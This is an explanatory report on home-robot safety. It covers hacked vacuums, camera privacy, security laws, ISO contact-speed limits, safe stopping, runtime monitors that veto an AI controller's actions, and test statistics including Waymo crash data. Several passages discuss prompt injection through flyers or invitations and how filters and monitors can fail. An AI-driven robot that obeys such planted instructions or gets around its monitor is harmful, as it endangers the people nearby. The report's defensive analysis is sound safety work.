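A backup can fail in the same way as the main system. If two independent sensors each fail once in 1,000 uses, they will fail together only once in a million. But if they run the same software, someone who can disable one can probably disable the other. Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of injected instructions and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

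A flaw in Shark robot vacuums shows how many devices one attack might reach. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a certificate taken from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region. The researcher took control only of a second vacuum he had bought, but over 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, about 674,000 of which gave replies linked to the command feature. SharkNinja fixed the flaw on its servers in July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals had used it.

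Most of the known cases involve researchers. Some attackers don't need a profit, even if few criminals would gain anything by moving a stranger's mower. ABC News in Australia reported that in 2024 intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities, shouted racist abuse through the speakers and used one to chase a dog. A vacuum can do little damage, so the low number of past attacks on such weak machines is poor evidence about the risk from a humanoid that can lift a pan of boiling water.

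The list of unsafe commands in an engineer's hazard analysis still applies to hacking, because a command to run hot water while someone is in the tub is dangerous whether it comes from a model's error or an intruder. The estimates of how often such commands occur don't apply, so it is better to assume that an attacker controls the software and ask how much harm the machine could then do. The Yarbo mower's emergency stop fails this test, because an intruder could undo it remotely.

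Feng and colleagues also argue that assessing cybersecurity and functional safety separately can miss risks that arise between them. A security team might rate remote access to a mower as a privacy problem, while a safety team assumes that only the owner can start the blades. Standards have begun to cover both; for example, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, added cybersecurity requirements.

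### Who can see the recordings

A device can harm people by recording them, even if it never moves. In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his DJI Romo robot vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, so that he could steer it with a PlayStation controller. The servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. He could have watched live video from strangers' homes, turned on microphones and compiled floor plans, but he reported the flaw instead.

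DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that the company had already found the problem in late January, that owners did not need to do anything, and that it found no evidence of misused data. But according to DroneXL (2026), DJI had declared the flaw fixed while thousands of vacuums were still reachable. Encrypting the video in transit would not have helped, because the servers had wrongly authorised the viewer to receive it.

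TechSpot points out that people at the company may also have access. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had viewed thousands of videos of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Reuters reported the same year that Tesla staff had shared private images from customers' cars. In 2022, MIT Technology Review traced leaked pictures of a woman on a toilet to a test version of iRobot's Roomba vacuum. Contractors had been labelling the images to train the company's AI. iRobot said the testers had agreed to the recording.

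Owners can at least read the terms and decide whether to buy. Bystanders have less choice, and how much depends on the place.

- **Bedrooms.** A guest or live-in carer has to ask the owner of a NEO humanoid to use its privacy settings. European data protection law exempts purely household activity, so a guest may have little claim against the host. The maker still has duties for the data it processes.
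- **Classrooms.** A pupil cannot walk out of a lesson to avoid a microphone, and school devices also go home. In 2010, a family sued Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania after its software photographed their son in his bedroom through a school laptop. The district had collected tens of thousands of webcam pictures and screenshots, and later settled.
- **Cars.** A passenger can choose a taxi without cameras. A pedestrian can't realistically avoid every driverless car on a public street.
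- **Workplaces.** European data protection regulators consider employees' consent unreliable because refusing could cost them their jobs. An employer usually needs another legal basis for recording, and must limit what it collects.

Refusing to be recorded can also conflict with safety. A robot carrying hot soup shouldn't work with its cameras covered, so a guest who wants privacy needs the robot to put down the soup and leave the room. Recordings also help investigators, as the school bus's cameras did in Austin. A reasonable compromise would be to process most images on the machine and delete them immediately, keeping only the moments around a collision or a serious mistake. A visible light would show visitors when the machine is recording, although a hacker might be able to turn off a light that software controls.

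### What the security rules require

ETSI EN 303 645 is the main European security standard for consumer devices that connect to the internet. It is voluntary and covers topics such as passwords, updates and secure communication. It also requires makers to tell users what sensors a device has, but this does little for a visitor who never sees the manual. DJI says that the Romo is certified to this standard and two others but doesn't give the dates, so it is unclear whether an assessor passed the vacuum while the flaw was open.

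The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 made three of the standard's basic requirements law in the UK from 29 April 2024. Makers must state how long they will provide security updates, but the law sets no minimum, so a maker could comply by announcing a very short period. Makers that break the law can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

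The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026)). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The remaining duties, including conformity assessment before sale, apply from 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). Products sold before that date are generally exempt from them unless the maker substantially modifies the products later, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The reporting duty does cover older products, even after support has ended.

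None of these rules was written around prompt injection, and the three best-known requirements do little to stop it.

| Requirement | ETSI EN 303 645 | UK law | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Does it address prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default passwords | Yes | Yes | Requires secure default settings and access control | No. The assistant is already logged in, so the attacker needs no password |
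| Vulnerability reporting | Public contact for researchers | The same, with response times | The same, plus reports to authorities | Partly. It can speed up a fix after someone finds an attack |
| A stated support period | Yes | Yes, with no minimum length | Usually at least five years | Indirectly. Defences need updates, but updates do not guarantee that they work |

The password rule is still worth having because it targets the flaw that exposed Yarbo's mowers. Reporting is also useful, and Nassi and colleagues reached Google through its existing programme for outside researchers. The EU's 24-hour reporting deadline would not have applied to their findings because it concerns flaws that malicious attackers have exploited. Makers must also keep a product's software updated, but a new filter may block only the wording its developers have already seen.

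From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act's general duties could matter more than these three requirements. Makers will have to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and limit the ways someone could attack it. A company selling an assistant that can open windows could hardly leave prompt injection out of that assessment. But the Act sets no maximum acceptable success rate for injected instructions. ETSI wrote a separate voluntary standard for AI systems, EN 304 223, with threats such as indirect prompt injection in mind.

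The United States has relied on a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, whose QR code is meant to link buyers to security information such as the support period. The Federal Communications Commission approved the programme in March 2024. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead it, withdrew in December 2025, after the commission had begun investigating the company's links to China. No product carried the mark by then. The label's criteria cover access control, data protection and updates, so the label would not by itself show whether a robot would follow instructions printed on a flyer.

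A laboratory could test for that by hiding harmless instructions in invitations, emails and printed pages, then counting how often the device acted on them without the user's approval. The laboratory would have to keep the wording secret from makers, as in a toy test. Some testers should also try to beat the latest defences.

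## Robot safety engineering: limits on force, safe stopping and independent monitors

Robot safety engineers have relied on physical limits for decades. The strength of a robot's motors, for example, does not increase even if a flyer fools the robot's software.

### Remove, guard, warn

Under ISO 12100, the general machinery safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), designers first try to remove a hazard, then guard against it if they can't, and use warnings only for the risk that remains. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft standard that covers home robots, applies this order separately to hazards such as the robot's shape, its start-up and its autonomous decisions.

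A designer could remove the scalding hazard from the care-home bath by connecting the tub to a supply that never gets hotter than 44 °C. A guard might be a cut-off that closes the tap when a sensor reads too high, and a warning might be a line in the manual about testing the water. The temperature-limited supply protects the resident even if the robot has no power and nobody is paying attention, whereas the cut-off depends on a working sensor and the warning depends on someone in the room having read the manual and remembering it.

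Warnings achieve little in a home full of untrained people, so design and guards have to do more of the work there.

A force-limited robot can still be dangerous because of what it holds. A standards expert quoted in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* gave the example of a robot handling a knife, which still needs a guard. The 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard reflects this by classifying only applications, not robots, as collaborative, as *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains. An application includes the tool, the task and the surroundings, so a home robot's application changes whenever its owner asks it to do something different.

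### How reliable a guard has to be

A safeguard fails dangerously when it leaves people unprotected, for example when a cut-off no longer closes the tap. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades protective functions by how often they fail dangerously on average.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Longest average time between failures that the level guarantees |
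|---|---|---|
| a | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | About 333,000 hours |
| d | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 million hours |
| e | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 10 million hours |

To choose the level, the designer considers how serious an injury could be without the guard, how often people come near the hazard, and whether they could avoid the harm once it began. Level a is enough if the injury would be slight, people are rarely near the hazard and they could avoid the harm. The function needs level e if the injury would be serious and permanent, people are often near the hazard and the harm would be hard to avoid. The draft service-robot standard uses similar factors: severity, probability and the possibility of avoidance.

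A scald is a serious injury, but a resident spends little of the day in the bath. If the resident were a healthy adult who could pull a foot out of the water, the cut-off would need level c, but a resident with numb feet wouldn't notice the heat in time, which raises the requirement to level d. A designer who pictures a healthy adult will therefore choose a cut-off that isn't reliable enough for this resident.

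Designers reach the higher levels by using better parts, self-checks and duplication. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, normally required level d and a design in which no single fault could disable the protection. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit has a safety controller that meets level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

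Level d is a demanding standard for one machine, but failures add up across a fleet. If 10,000 robots each run for ten hours a day, the fleet runs for 100,000 hours daily. At the worst rate that level d permits, one robot would lose a given protective function every ten days on average. The loss would injure someone only if the function was needed before the fault was detected, so frequent self-checks matter.

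These rates cover only random breakdowns, not a temperature limit that someone set too high or software that mistakes a crouching child for a laundry basket.

### How fast a robot may touch someone

ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that share a workspace with people, describes four ways of working together. The robot can stop while a person is in the shared space, let a worker guide it by hand, slow down or stop as someone approaches, or limit its force so that a collision does little harm. For the last method, the designer needs to know how fast the robot may be moving when it touches someone.

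In their calculation, Zanella and colleagues treat the robot and the body part as two masses, *m*<sub>R</sub> and *m*<sub>H</sub>, with the body's soft tissue as a spring of stiffness *k* between them.

1. The robot hits the body part at speed *v*. The tissue compresses until both are moving at the same speed, *u*. Momentum stays the same, so *m*<sub>R</sub>*v* = (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>)*u*.
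2. By then the moving masses have lost some kinetic energy. Subtracting the energy after from the energy before gives ½*mv*<sup>2</sup>, where *m* = *m*<sub>R</sub>*m*<sub>H</sub> / (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>). This *m* is the reduced mass.
3. The lost energy has gone into the tissue. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*<sup>2</sup>/2*k*.
4. Setting the two energies equal, with *F* as the largest force the body part may receive, gives the speed limit:

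*v* = *F* / √(*mk*)

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the specification's values for each part of the body. An adult's chest has a force limit of 140 newtons (N), a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg. For a 30 kg robot, about the weight of the home humanoid NEO,

*m* = (30 × 40) / (30 + 40) ≈ 17.1 kg

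*v* = 140 / √(17.1 × 25,000) ≈ 0.21 metres per second.

That figure uses the force limit for sustained contact. The specification allows at least twice as much force for contact lasting under half a second, which raises the speed limit for a brief bump to 0.43 metres per second, about a third of walking pace. If the person has their back to a wall, their chest can't move away and the tissue absorbs all of the robot's energy, so the speed limit for sustained contact falls to 0.16 metres per second.

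The calculation uses the robot's whole mass, which makes sense for a walking robot because its body moves with its hand. For robots in general, ISO/TS 15066 lets designers use half the mass of the moving parts plus the load. Using 15 kg instead of 30 kg would raise the speed limit for a brief bump to 0.54 metres per second.

The table gives the limits for a brief bump from the same 30 kg robot on other parts of an adult's body.

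| Body part | Brief force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.43 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.53 m/s |
| Upper arm | 300 N | 30 N/mm | 3 kg | 1.05 m/s |
| Hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.33 m/s |
| Face | No impact allowed | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | – |

A free hand can tolerate contact with a faster robot than a hand lying flat on a table can, because the free hand is light and the robot pushes it aside.

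There is also a limit on pressure, which matters when the contact area is small. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) applies a limit of 240 N per square centimetre for brief contact with the chest. If NEO's weight were behind a fingertip with an area of one square centimetre, the speed limit would fall from 0.43 to 0.37 metres per second.

These limits are fairly cautious for a healthy adult because they are based on the pressure at which contact starts to hurt, which is well below the pressure that injures. They are calculated as if tissue behaved like a simple spring, which is only roughly true. The speed limit applies to the relative speed of the person and the robot, so someone who runs into a stationary robot can exceed it. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could do to remain "safe" in that case, which the formula can't be used to determine.

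Designers can raise the permitted speed by making the robot lighter or softer. Padding as springy as a person's chest would halve the combined stiffness and raise the speed limit by about 40%. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi used motor control to make an arm respond as though it were lighter, which let their robots move faster within the specification. Padding is safer than motor control because it still works when the software has crashed.

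A load lowers the speed limit less than one might expect. If the robot carried 25 kg, the limit for a brief bump to the chest would fall only to 0.37 metres per second. The formula has no term for temperature, so it gives the same limit for a pan of boiling water as for a pan of cold water.

### Why adult limits don't settle the case of a child

The force limits rest largely on a University of Mainz study that measured the pain thresholds of 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. Changing only the body mass in the speed formula does not make it suitable for children. If a small child's chest has an effective mass of 10 kg, and the adult force limit and stiffness stay the same, the reduced mass falls to 7.5 kg and the permitted speed for a brief bump rises from 0.43 to 0.65 metres per second.

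The arithmetic is correct. A light body moves out of the way more easily, so its tissue absorbs less energy. But the collision would leave the child moving at about 0.49 metres per second, compared with 0.18 for the adult, and the child could then fall against a table or onto the floor. The model does not include these second impacts.

The adult force limit is also wrong for a child. In this example, the child's safe speed would be lower than the adult's if a child could tolerate less than 185 N, two-thirds of the adult limit. A child's limit is hard to measure, partly because a toddler can't reliably report when pressure becomes pain. The adult limit may not suit frail older people either, since the study's volunteers were healthy.

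Height also matters, because a robot's hand that is level with an adult's waist is level with a four-year-old's face, where the specification allows no impact. ISO's draft report on contact limits for machinery in general, *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* (2025), would not fill this gap. It covers the body only up to the shoulders, and ISO has referred it back to its committee.

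Keeping the robot at a distance also relies on assumptions about adults. The robot has to begin to stop while the person is far enough away to avoid contact. Suppose it moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds. It travels 0.35 metres before stopping. In that half second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the usual figure in machinery standards, covers 0.8 metres, so the robot needs a gap of 1.15 metres. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres, so the robot needs a gap of 1.85 metres.

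The draft service-robot standard acknowledges the problem in a footnote. It tells designers who use the existing data on approach speeds and body dimensions to consider whether those data suit elderly people and children. This is good advice, but designers who decide the data don't suit these groups will still need other data.

### When switching off is dangerous

A safe state is a harmless condition that a machine can enter when something goes wrong. For a robot arm bolted to the floor, engineers can usually create one by cutting the power. Brakes then lock the joints, the arm holds its position, and people can walk away. The emergency stop is reliable because it needs very little to work.

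A humanoid without power falls over. If its centre of mass is 0.8 metres above the ground, a 30 kg robot has

30 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 235 joules

of energy to lose on the way down. The brief force limit for an adult's chest corresponds to 280<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules. Only part of the fall's energy would reach a person underneath, but it would take less than 1% of it to exceed the limit.

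A category 0 stop cuts a machine's power immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control before cutting the power. Heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that Digit's emergency button triggers a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling. This works well when the danger is outside the robot, such as when a person has stepped in front of it. It can't help if a leg motor or the balance software is faulty, because the controlled stop needs both. Balancing has therefore become a safety function, and it is much harder to make reliable than a switch that cuts the power.

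Cutting a car's power at 65 mph would leave it without steering in traffic, and stopping in the lane is only somewhat better. After a fault, the car needs enough working sensors, steering and brakes to reach the side of the road. Engineers call such a system fail-operational, and it usually requires backups for its most important parts.

The right way to stop also depends on what the robot is holding, which could be a pan or a resident. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that companies using autonomous industrial robots should define approved exit states in advance, so that a robot that loses permission to continue does not create a new problem by stopping. A factory can do this for a few jobs, but the maker of a home robot that accepts any request would have to find a small number of ways of stopping that suit nearly every request, such as lowering the load slowly to the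 nearest clear surface.

### A robot that kneels

To reduce the danger of a fall, Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, can move away, stop or sit down when it detects a person nearby. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the company's promotional video, in which the robot drops to its knees when someone comes around a corner. This makes mechanical sense, though it looks like fear, because a robot that is already low and stable has a much shorter distance to fall and can switch off its motors with less risk to anyone beside it.

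Agility calls the approach cooperative safety. The company explains in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that a robot coming down an aisle must recognise that it has met a person rather than a stone pillar, then power off parts of itself. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, which limited the jobs they could do. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said no warehouse could surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls.

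There is still little evidence that it works. Digit 5 will not ship until 2027. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but its robots had to stay behind barriers throughout. Those hours are good evidence that Digits can move boxes all day, but almost none about what happens when a worker with a trolley cuts across a robot's path.

Kneeling also takes time. If the robot needs a second to get down, a person walking towards it covers 1.6 metres, which is a lot at a blind corner. The safeguard depends on the robot detecting people. *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a press release in which Agility credits "proprietary AI algorithms and multiple sensor technologies" with monitoring for people. If those algorithms mistake a worker bending over a crate for part of the crate, the robot won't kneel. A more cautious robot would treat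 any object it didn't recognise as a person, but it would often kneel unnecessarily.

Agility is working with FORT Robotics to add protection from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a person stop a robot immediately, and systems that extend what the robot can detect beyond the range of its own sensors. A sensor mounted on the building, for example, could cover a blind corner that the robot's cameras can't see around. The pendant is useful as a last resort, but a supervisor watching hundreds of reliable robots will be poor at noticing when one needs to be stopped.

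Kneeling is also easier for a robot in a warehouse than at home, where a cat or a toddler's foot may be under its knees, or it may be on a staircase with nowhere to kneel. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable than wheeled ones and pose a bigger risk near people. For many household jobs, a robot with a heavy wheeled base would avoid the problem because it stays upright without power, although it would have trouble with stairs. Using one would follow the first step in the engineer's order, which is to remove the hazard.

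### A simple controller with a veto

Nobody can yet check a large AI model the way an engineer checks an emergency stop. One workaround is to let the model propose actions and have a much simpler controller, called a runtime monitor, approve or block them. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a well-known version, with the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's main flight controller was new and sophisticated, and a second one used the older, proven control rules of the 747.

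In a robot, the process repeats many times a second:

1. The AI proposes a movement, such as swinging the right hand towards the kettle at 1 metre per second.
2. The monitor reads its own sensors, which should be separate from the AI's, and works out where the hand would be a moment later.
3. It checks whether the robot could still reach a safe state from there. If so, the movement goes ahead.
4. If not, the monitor slows the movement or replaces it with a fallback, such as holding still.

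The third step matters most, because a monitor that acts only when the limit is reached will act too late. Suppose the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the arm can slow by 5 metres per second every second. At 1 metre per second, the hand travels 0.1 metres before braking and another 0.1 while braking, so the monitor has to respond when a person is still 0.2 metres away. At 2 metres per second, the distance is 0.6 metres. The rule that limits how fast bath water may warm near its maximum temperature works on the same principle.

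The monitor makes reliability easier to calculate. Even if the AI proposes a dangerously fast movement every hour, none will reach the motors until the monitor fails, and a monitor at performance level d fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. The maker can also replace the AI every month without repeating all the work on the monitor, if the robot's body and its limits stay the same.

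In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published guidance on this subject in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The report distinguishes AI used inside a protective function from non-AI protective functions that keep an AI-controlled machine safe. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing functional safety standards to the first class. They can't fully apply those standards to the second, but they can find other methods to achieve the necessary properties. No known methods are enough for the third.

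A monitor that measures the speed of a robot's hand contains no AI, so the existing standards fit it well. Digit 5's person detection is a harder case because an AI algorithm is part of the protection. Even a reliable safety controller will not make the robot kneel for a person who has not been detected. TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor that would set requirements, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440.

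### What a monitor can't measure

A simple controller can enforce limits only on quantities that a simple device can measure. It would stop a robot from swinging a pill bottle at someone's head, but not from delivering the wrong medicine, because the robot makes the same movement whichever medicine it delivers.

| Hazard | What the monitor could check | Would it catch the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| A hand moving too fast near a person | Speed and distance | Yes, if its sensors detect the person |
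| An arm pressing on someone | Force at the joints | Yes, once contact has begun |
| Scalding bath water | Temperature at the tap | Yes, against a fixed limit |
| A pallet left in front of a fire exit | Position on a map | Yes, if the map shows the exit |
| A boiling pan carried above a toddler | Position and weight of the pan | Only with a heat sensor and a way to detect the child |
| The wrong medicine | Barcode on the packet | Partly |
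| A frightening answer to a child | Very little | No |

Engineers can sometimes use a measurement to catch a hazard that depends on what an object is, such as the wrong medicine. A scanner can compare the barcode on a packet with the resident's prescription and keep the robot's hand closed if they don't match. Hospitals already use barcode checks with nurses. In *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (2010), Poon and colleagues found that nurses made errors other than wrong timing in 11.5% of observed doses on units without barcode scanning, and 6.8% on units with it. That is a large improvement, but it leaves more than half of the errors. A barcode doesn't show whether the pills in an unmarked cup came from that packet, or whether the robot is standing in front of the right resident.

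A second AI model could review the first one's plans and would notice some of these problems. It might recognise that a pan on the stove was boiling, for instance. But engineers can't check it completely, as they can a simple controller, and if both models learned from similar data they may make the same mistakes. It is better to treat the second model as an extra precaution than to credit it as a level d function.

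A monitor can also do harm by intervening. If it stops the robot every time a dog walks past, the owner will look for a way to turn the monitor off. If its fallback is to make the robot hold still, the robot's arm could keep pressing on the person the monitor was meant to protect. Designers therefore have to set the monitor's limits loosely enough for the robot to do useful work and choose a fallback for each kind of contact.

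### Which standard covers which robot

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology was advancing. ISO has published a new edition of one relevant standard and is preparing three more. An ISO standard normally goes through a working draft, a committee draft, a draft for public voting and a final draft before publication. The stages given below for the three unpublished standards are as of June 2026.

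| Standard | Covers | Stage | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published in 2025 | Robots outside industry |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots, for personal and professional use | Final draft, awaiting approval | Toys, medical robots, industrial robots, and lawnmowers and cleaning robots with their own standards |
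| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that need power to stay balanced | Committee draft | Homes and any place open to the public |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Second working draft | Robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers |

The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new version includes the rules for collaborative work, among them the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066, which are unchanged. Its second part covers the integrator, the party that installs the robot at a site. The standard doesn't apply to consumer robots, although ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that designers of those robots can use the standard's principles.

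ISO 13482 is the most important standard for home robots. The first edition dates from 2014, when few people expected to buy a humanoid. ISO registered the final draft of its replacement for approval in July 2025, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed it at that stage almost a year later. The 2024 draft added cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts, and stopped covering robots that carry people. It lists mental stress as a hazard but excludes toys, such as talking bears.

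No existing standard fully covered humanoid robots in factories. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by the British trade association MTA, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance, and ISO 13482 excludes industrial sites. Work on the new standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta, a company in the working group, so it should appear around mid-2028. The new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will apply only where the public is absent or restricted. The same humanoid would therefore come under ISO 25785-1 in a warehouse and ISO 13482 in a shop, although the way it falls over would be the same in both.

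A common standard could help with that. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the draft of ISO 25874, recognises that people of "any age or ability" may use service robots. But the current draft excludes every robot that already comes under ISO 10218 or ISO 13482. It is also the least advanced of the three drafts, and its scope could still change.

### The dispute over the home robot standard

In May 2026, Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticised the revised ISO 13482 in the IEEE Spectrum article *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*. Lee argues that a home robot's safety depends on the person as well as the machine, because the robot changes what the person does and the person's response changes what the robot does next. The revision recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong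 autonomous decisions, but in Lee's view it lacks binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for harm that arises from this interaction.

Lee also rejects the usual remedy of limiting the conditions in which a robot may work, because a robot that is safe only with healthy adults in standard rooms isn't really a home robot. The people who write the standard have to choose whose walk and reactions count as normal. Older adults are among the main intended users, but Lee says the working groups do not systematically include them.

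Part of this criticism is too harsh. The 2024 draft has a clause on autonomous decisions with its own requirements for verification and validation, and a mandatory annex on how well safety functions must perform. ISO is also not responsible for enforcement, since its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract relies on them. Other annexes relate the draft to European machinery law, which would be the source of any legal force it has in Europe.

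The point about representation is stronger because representation affects the numbers used in safety design. Basing contact limits on healthy adults and approach speeds on walking workers is a choice about who counts as normal, even if nobody intended it.

Lee's main argument also reveals a weakness in force limits. Suppose an older man loses his balance and grabs a robot's arm. The monitor treats the sudden force as a collision, and the robot pulls back as it would if it had hit someone's chest. The man falls, even though the robot stayed within every contact limit. To protect him, the robot would have to hold firm under a force it should normally yield to, which means telling a grab from a collision in a fraction of a second. A laboratory could test for this by asking older volunteers in safety harnesses to lean on the robot without warning.

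## How much testing shows that a system is safe enough

Frequent mistakes are easy to measure. If a robot makes 100 mistakes a day, like the one Rachman and colleagues describe, a tester could estimate its error rate in an afternoon. Serious injuries are much rarer, so even a perfect test record may be weak evidence of how often a robot would cause them. Suppose 20 volunteers in safety harnesses lean on a robot's arm and it holds firm each time. A robot that dropped one person in ten would still have a 12% chance of passing.

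### The rule of three

A short calculation gives the most that a clean record can prove.

1. If a machine fails with probability *p* in each trial, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.
2. Find the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely, by setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.
3. Take natural logarithms of both sides: *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
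4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a robot runs 1,000 baths without overheating the water, its maker can claim with 95% confidence that it overheats fewer than 3 baths per 1,000, because a robot with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. For a test of *n* baths, the limit is about 3/*n* with no failures, 4.7/*n* with one and 6.3/*n* with two.

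The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the failure rate stays constant, that testers notice every failure and that the tests resemble real use. A thousand baths in one test bathroom are weak evidence of how the robot will perform in other people's homes. If the maker updates the robot's model after the 900th bath, only the last 100 baths are direct evidence about the new version.

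### From miles to hours

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car was no deadlier, a company would need

3 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, they would need 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving alone before they put the cars on sale.

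Testing of a home robot is naturally measured in hours. Showing that it causes less than one serious injury per million hours takes about three million hours of operation without one. A thousand robots working ten hours a day would need 300 days to reach that total, and the maker would probably want to update them several times in that period. The target is also not very strict, because 10,000 robots that only just met it, working the same hours, would seriously injure someone every ten days on average.

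Agility's humanoids have worked 65,000 hours behind barriers. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, the record would rule out only injury rates above about one per 22,000 hours.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis have a public record long enough to compare with that of human drivers. Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the taxis' crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

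| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 94 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 44 | 82% | 64–92% |

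The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, with some rounding. The intervals are calculated from those counts and account only for random variation in the number of Waymo's crashes, so they would not show whether the human benchmark was badly chosen.

Waymo builds that benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

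Waymo is assessing its own product. But federal regulators require the crash reports it uses, the methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its researchers, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial crashes, so the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for driverless Waymos, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60–75%). Crashes with a known injury were 81% less frequent (68–89%).

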